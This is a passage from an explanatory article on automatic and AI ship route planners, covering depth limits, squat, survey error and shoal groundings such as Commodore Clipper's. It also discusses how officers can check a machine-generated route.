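- **Weather and fuel optimisers** choose a route, and often a speed, to save time or fuel in the forecast conditions. *BERS* (2026) is a recent algorithm that also tries to bring the ship in just in time for its berth.
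- **Learned planners** work from records of where ships have gone, mostly their AIS broadcasts. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Data-Driven Maritime Navigation* (2025) trains one by trial and error, with rewards for good routes.

Some products use machine learning for tasks unrelated to depth. In Riviera's *How to use AI to master voyage planning through turbulent seas*, a representative of the weather company StormGeo credits AI with more accurate forecasts. Better forecasts can save fuel, but they don't help a ship avoid a sandbank.

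### How a planner finds a route

Most planners share the same core:

1. The software divides the sea into cells, or scatters points over it and joins them up. Either way it gets a graph, a network of places and the steps between them.
2. It removes every cell where the charted depth is less than a limit, and every cell too close to land or another danger.
3. It gives each remaining step a cost, such as distance, time or fuel.
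4. It searches for the cheapest chain of steps from departure to destination.
5. It simplifies the chain into straight legs between waypoints.

The search often uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which records the lowest total weight (such as distance or time) found so far for reaching each cell. It repeatedly takes the unprocessed cell with the lowest total and checks whether going through that cell lowers the totals for its neighbours. When it processes the destination, no route through the permitted cells has a lower total. A variant called A* adds an estimate of the distance left so that it tries promising cells first.

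*An automatic route design algorithm for intelligent ships* follows this pattern closely. It divides the chart into triangles, calculates a safe depth for the ship, excludes areas shallower than that, and runs Dijkstra's algorithm on the rest. The weight of each step accounts for how sea conditions affect the ship's speed.

Learned planners often differ mainly in how they build the route network. *Shipping map* (Liu, Zhang and Liu, 2025) generates the grid from AIS data. *Adaptive path planning for dry bulk carriers under sudden maritime disturbances* (2026) groups AIS positions into junctions, joins them into a network and adds detours around restricted areas.

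A route-planning grid with large cells can miss shoals. *Trans-Arctic route feasibility on a pan-Arctic grid under bathymetric and sea-ice constraints* (2025) uses cells half a degree across, which is 30 nautical miles from north to south. Each cell gets a single depth, interpolated at its centre from a finer map, so all of Haisborough Sand could fit inside one cell without affecting its depth. That resolution is acceptable for studying whether Arctic routes are feasible, but too coarse for steering a ship.

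*Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) addresses a problem much closer in scale to an officer's. It simulates a 36 m vessel entering the Norwegian harbour of Kristiansund through a narrow passage with shallows on both sides. The planner excludes all water shallower than 6 m, then estimates the probability of a hazardous event for each candidate move. The researchers assumed the vessel could stop and turn on the spot, which a loaded cargo ship can't do, and they didn't test the planner on a real ship.

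### The Guernsey shoal as a planning problem

Commodore Clipper hit a shoal charted at 5.2 m. Suppose a planner has to take the ferry from B1 to B5 on the small grid below. Each cell is 0.1 nautical miles across, and every depth except the shoal's is invented:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 m | 8.5 m | 8.0 m | 8.8 m | 9.5 m |
| B | 11.0 m | 9.0 m | **5.2 m** | 9.4 m | 12.0 m |
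| C | 4.0 m | 3.5 m | 2.8 m | 4.1 m | 4.6 m |

The result depends on the depth limit:

| Limit | Source of the limit | Cheapest route | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 m | The master's sum, without squat | Straight along row B, over the shoal | 0.40 miles |
| 6.3 m | The company's formula, with squat | Up to A2, along to A4, down to B5 | 0.48 miles |
| 7.5 m | The same, plus the possible survey error | Up to A2, along to A4, down to B5 | 0.48 miles |
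| 10 m | The next deeper contour on the chart | None | – |

All four searches are correct. With a limit of 5.0 m, the shoal counts as open water and the shortest route crosses it. Commodore Clipper's master would have arrived at this limit by subtracting 1.0 m of tide from the 6.0 m of water he wanted. An automatic planner using his arithmetic would have repeated his mistake and plotted a route over the rock.

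Unsuitable limits therefore remain a danger. A limit that is too deep causes false alarms in an ECDIS, but in a planner it causes a long detour or no route at all, which the officer will almost certainly notice. The obvious response is to try shallower limits until a route appears, which is safe only if the officer knows how shallow the limit can safely be. A limit that is too shallow causes neither problem, so the officer may not notice it.

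A better planner would calculate the limit itself. According to Ocean News' *ChartWorld Launches Route Network API for the Shipping Industry*, users of one commercial service enter the ship's static draught and safety margins. Static draught doesn't include squat, so unless the service adds squat separately, the user has to remember to include it in the margins.

Squat also depends on speed, which an optimiser may be choosing at the same time as the route. Commodore Clipper's estimated squat of 1.46 m at 18 knots would shrink to about 0.65 m at 12 knots, lowering the depth limit by 0.8 m. If the software later raises the speed to meet an arrival time, it has to recalculate the limit and search for a route again.

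The tide causes a similar problem, since the limit for each cell depends on when the ship gets there. The Kristiansund planner already converts distance into arrival time to predict where other vessels will be, so it could presumably look up the tide for the same moment.

### A route that ignored the draught

The best available test of a commercial route planner found that the planner didn't use the ship's actual draught. NAVTOR, a Norwegian navigation company, had used machine learning on AIS data to generate routes between ports worldwide. *Application of a Simulation-Based V&V Approach to Automatic Voyage Planning* (Akkermann and Hjollo, 2023) compared those routes with routes that real ships had taken. Akkermann worked for the German Aerospace Center and Hjollo for NAVTOR, so the test wasn't fully independent, although the paper did report the draught fault.

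One example was a voyage from Abbot Point in Australia to Mundra in India by MV Balzani, a ship with a draught of 13.5 m:

| Route | Length (nautical miles) | Deep enough for Balzani? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference route from Balzani's own AIS data | 6,825 | Yes |
| Route that ships sail most often | 5,837 | No |
| Automatic route | 5,976 | No |
| Automatic route after a user blocked two passages | 6,830 | Yes |

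The automatic route went inside the Great Barrier Reef, as many ships with a shallower draught do. To prevent this, the user had to select "blockers" for the Gannet and Varzin passages, and the software then routed the ship round Papua New Guinea. But an officer has to know that those passages are too shallow for the ship before blocking them, and one as inexperienced as Ovit's third officer might well not know.

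The example also shows how hard it is to design a good test. One of the researchers' goals was for an automatic route to be within 10% of the length of the route most used by that type of vessel. Compared with the most-sailed route in the table, the unsafe route passes because it is 2% longer, while the safe one fails because it is 17% longer. Comparing ships of the same type would fix this only if they also had similar draughts.

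By the time of publication, Akkermann and Hjollo had checked 93 of their 386 chosen routes and reported that these met 98% of the safety targets. They judged the routes "fundamentally safe" for navigation, provided someone on board adapted them to the ship. The remaining 2% would be much more serious if it involved routes through shallow water than if it involved slightly long routes. NAVTOR may also have changed the planner since 2023.

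### Old surveys and other ships' tracks

A planner that reads only the charted depth relies on it even where the survey was poor. MAIB's (2015) report on Commodore Clipper cites the barge Octopus, which grounded in Orkney in 2006 on an uncharted patch 7.1 m deep. The nearest sounding on the chart was 26 m, and the last survey dated from the 1840s. Such a planner, using that chart, would have treated the patch as deep enough for a ship that needed 10 m.

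Admiralty advises officers to allow for the quality of the chart data when they set the safety contour. An AI route planner could do this by subtracting the possible survey error from each charted depth before applying the limit. It would then have treated the Guernsey shoal as 4.0 m deep instead of 5.2 m, and even the master's 5.0 m limit would have excluded it. Where the survey's accuracy has not been assessed, as in the strait where Nova Cura was lost, the planner has no error to subtract. It should then warn the officer that the accuracy is unknown, or avoid the area if it can.

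Other ships' tracks are useful because they don't depend on the survey. If hundreds of ships with a draught of 10 m have crossed a patch of sea, it is probably deep enough for another ship with the same draught. But a track shows only that the ship got across at that moment, so Commodore Clipper's usual tracks would have been a poor guide to the Little Russel at low water.

A bad limit may be harder to find in a planner that imitates people. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Experienced captains vs. conventional AI* (2026) announces a planner by Higaki and colleagues that models how humans navigate and balances safety, efficiency and rules "implicitly". Captains may well find its routes natural, but if the balance exists only in what the model has learned, an auditor can't look it up on a settings page. The designer could still apply an ordinary depth limit to the finished route.

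### Can an officer check a machine's route?

Ovit's third officer checked his own route by scrolling along it, and missed the Varne Bank. An officer who checks an automatic route the same way has one advantage over him and Muros's second officer, because the route is not the officer's own work. But drawing a route by hand makes an officer look at each part of the chart at least once, whereas an automatic route arrives complete and is tempting to approve at a glance.

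Akkermann and Hjollo found that the automatic planner cut planning time, including a safety check, by up to 70%, and the time saved could go towards a better check. Nobody on Ovit was short of time for this, though; the master just didn't look at the plan. According to MAIB (2014), the company's risk assessment listed a faulty passage plan as a hazard, with checklists and a guide to bridge procedures as the protection against it. The third officer filled in the planning checklist himself.

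A master who signs a junior officer's plan without looking at it will probably do the same with a computer's plan, perhaps more readily. NAVTOR's disclaimer made the user solely responsible for deciding whether the route was safe, which settles who is to blame but doesn't ensure that anyone checks the route.

The built-in route check may add very little. According to Raymarine's *How Safety Parameters Shape Navigation*, systems such as Pathfinder use only the safety contour, and no other depth setting, to detect hazards. If the planner and the route check both use 5 m, and the chart has a 5 m contour, the check will not flag a route over the 5.2 m shoal.

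Ovit's officers misread their route-check page, but here an officer could read the page correctly and still be misled if the limit behind it is wrong. Any warning left on a short list should at least stand out, unlike the one among 3,000 on Muros.

Running a second search algorithm doesn't necessarily reveal an error in the map. *Routing-Method Effects on Distance, Time, Fuel, and Emissions in Europe-Asia Trade* (2025) confirms that Dijkstra's algorithm and A* give the same distances on the same map of the sea. That is a sensible test of the search, but two algorithms will also give the same route over a shoal if the map marks the shoal as open water.

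An independent check needs different data, different software with its own depth limit, or a person who knows the waters. Each finds different faults:

| Check | Wrong depth limit | Wrong chart | Fault in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route check with the same limit and chart | No | No | Probably |
| Second planner, same chart, separately calculated limit | Yes | No | Probably |
| Tracks of ships with a similar draught | Often | Often | Often |
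| Local pilot or experienced master | Often | Sometimes | Often |

The easiest check is probably to compare the minimum depth along the route, which ChartWorld's service reports, with the depth the ship needs. The officer must calculate the required depth separately, because Commodore Clipper's master would have approved a reported minimum of 5.2 m.

Comparing a new route with old ones is nearly as easy. Ovit had passed through the Dover Strait three times in the previous three months, but the third officer didn't compare his plan with earlier passages. A program could have laid the new line over the old ones and highlighted the part that crossed the bank.

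Local knowledge includes things that may not be in the data. In the Little Russel, Guernsey's pilots pass west of a shoal called Boue de la Rade, whereas Commodore Clipper's company had approved a route to the east. MAIB considered the pilots' route safer because officers on it can keep two landmarks in line and see at once if the ship drifts. A planner that minimises distance would not favour a route for its landmarks. *Sea captains' views on automated ship route optimization in ice-covered waters* asks whether all the factors that navigators use have been digitised yet, and for this channel they may well not have been.

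Chatbots need even more checking. *Maritime Mission Planning for Unmanned Surface Vessel using Large Language Model* (2025) uses GPT-4 to turn written instructions into plans for uncrewed vessels, but a general chatbot may answer without using a chart or a search. In PassageMaker's *AI Marine Navigation*, a boating writer asked for routes that stayed safely in the channels. Many of the waypoints were on land, and the routes still crossed land after several corrections. Lu Heikell, an expert on cruising routes, was also unimpressed by an AI-generated passage plan. These are anecdotes about leisure boating, and waypoints on land are easy to see, while a waypoint on a shoal would look much more plausible.

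### What planners fix, and what officers might forget

An important difference from ECDIS is that an automatic planner with correct limits, a detailed chart and a sound search shouldn't draw a route across a sandbank. An ECDIS lets an officer draw one and is designed to warn about it afterwards. Such a planner would have removed the main cause of the groundings of Ovit, CFL Performer and Muros, even if their crews had ignored every alarm.

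An AI planner would also make changes under way safer. Muros's master wanted to go through the Sunk, and a planner could have searched for a complete new route that way in the time the second officer spent dragging waypoints. The danger returns if an officer moves one of the planner's waypoints by hand, so the software should check the changed legs immediately.

Approving routes is harder when the planner replans continuously. The planner in *Risk-Informed Path Planning* starts a new search as soon as the last one ends, to keep up with changes in its surroundings. Nobody can approve every new route, so the master would have to approve the limits and a corridor for the planner to stay inside.

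None of these studies measures how many groundings automatic planners prevent. The case for the planners rests on how their search works, on simulations and on comparisons with past routes. That case is still strong for routes across well-charted banks, because the software is designed to exclude shallow cells.

The other concern is that officers who stop planning routes will get worse at spotting bad ones. The master of Kaami had mostly checked other people's plans for six years before he had to make his own. Lack of practice may have contributed to the ship's grounding, but it was far from the only problem on board.

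Research from 2025 deals more with seafarers' preferences than with their loss of skill. In *Bridging the Gap on the Bridge*, Zoubir, Gruner and colleagues (2025) broke route planning into tasks with the help of three experts, then asked 65 seafarers to rate the key ones. Their companion study, *Autonomy aweigh* (2025), found that seafarers preferred to have software gather and analyse the information but wanted to choose the route themselves. An aid designed that way would keep officers in practice at choosing routes, though perhaps not at finding dangers.

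The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* (2026) reports supporters' view that AI watchkeeping aids support good officers and can help train the rest. This is plausible, but it comes from people who favour the technology, and it concerns collision avoidance more than planning. To measure a loss of planning skill, researchers would have to test the same officers before and after a long period with an automatic planner, and compare them with officers who kept planning by hand.

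Companies needn't wait for that result. An officer could plan one in every few voyages by hand before seeing the automatic route, then explain any large difference to the master. This would take up some of the time that automatic planning saves, but it would keep the officer in practice and give the master a second route to compare with the computer's.
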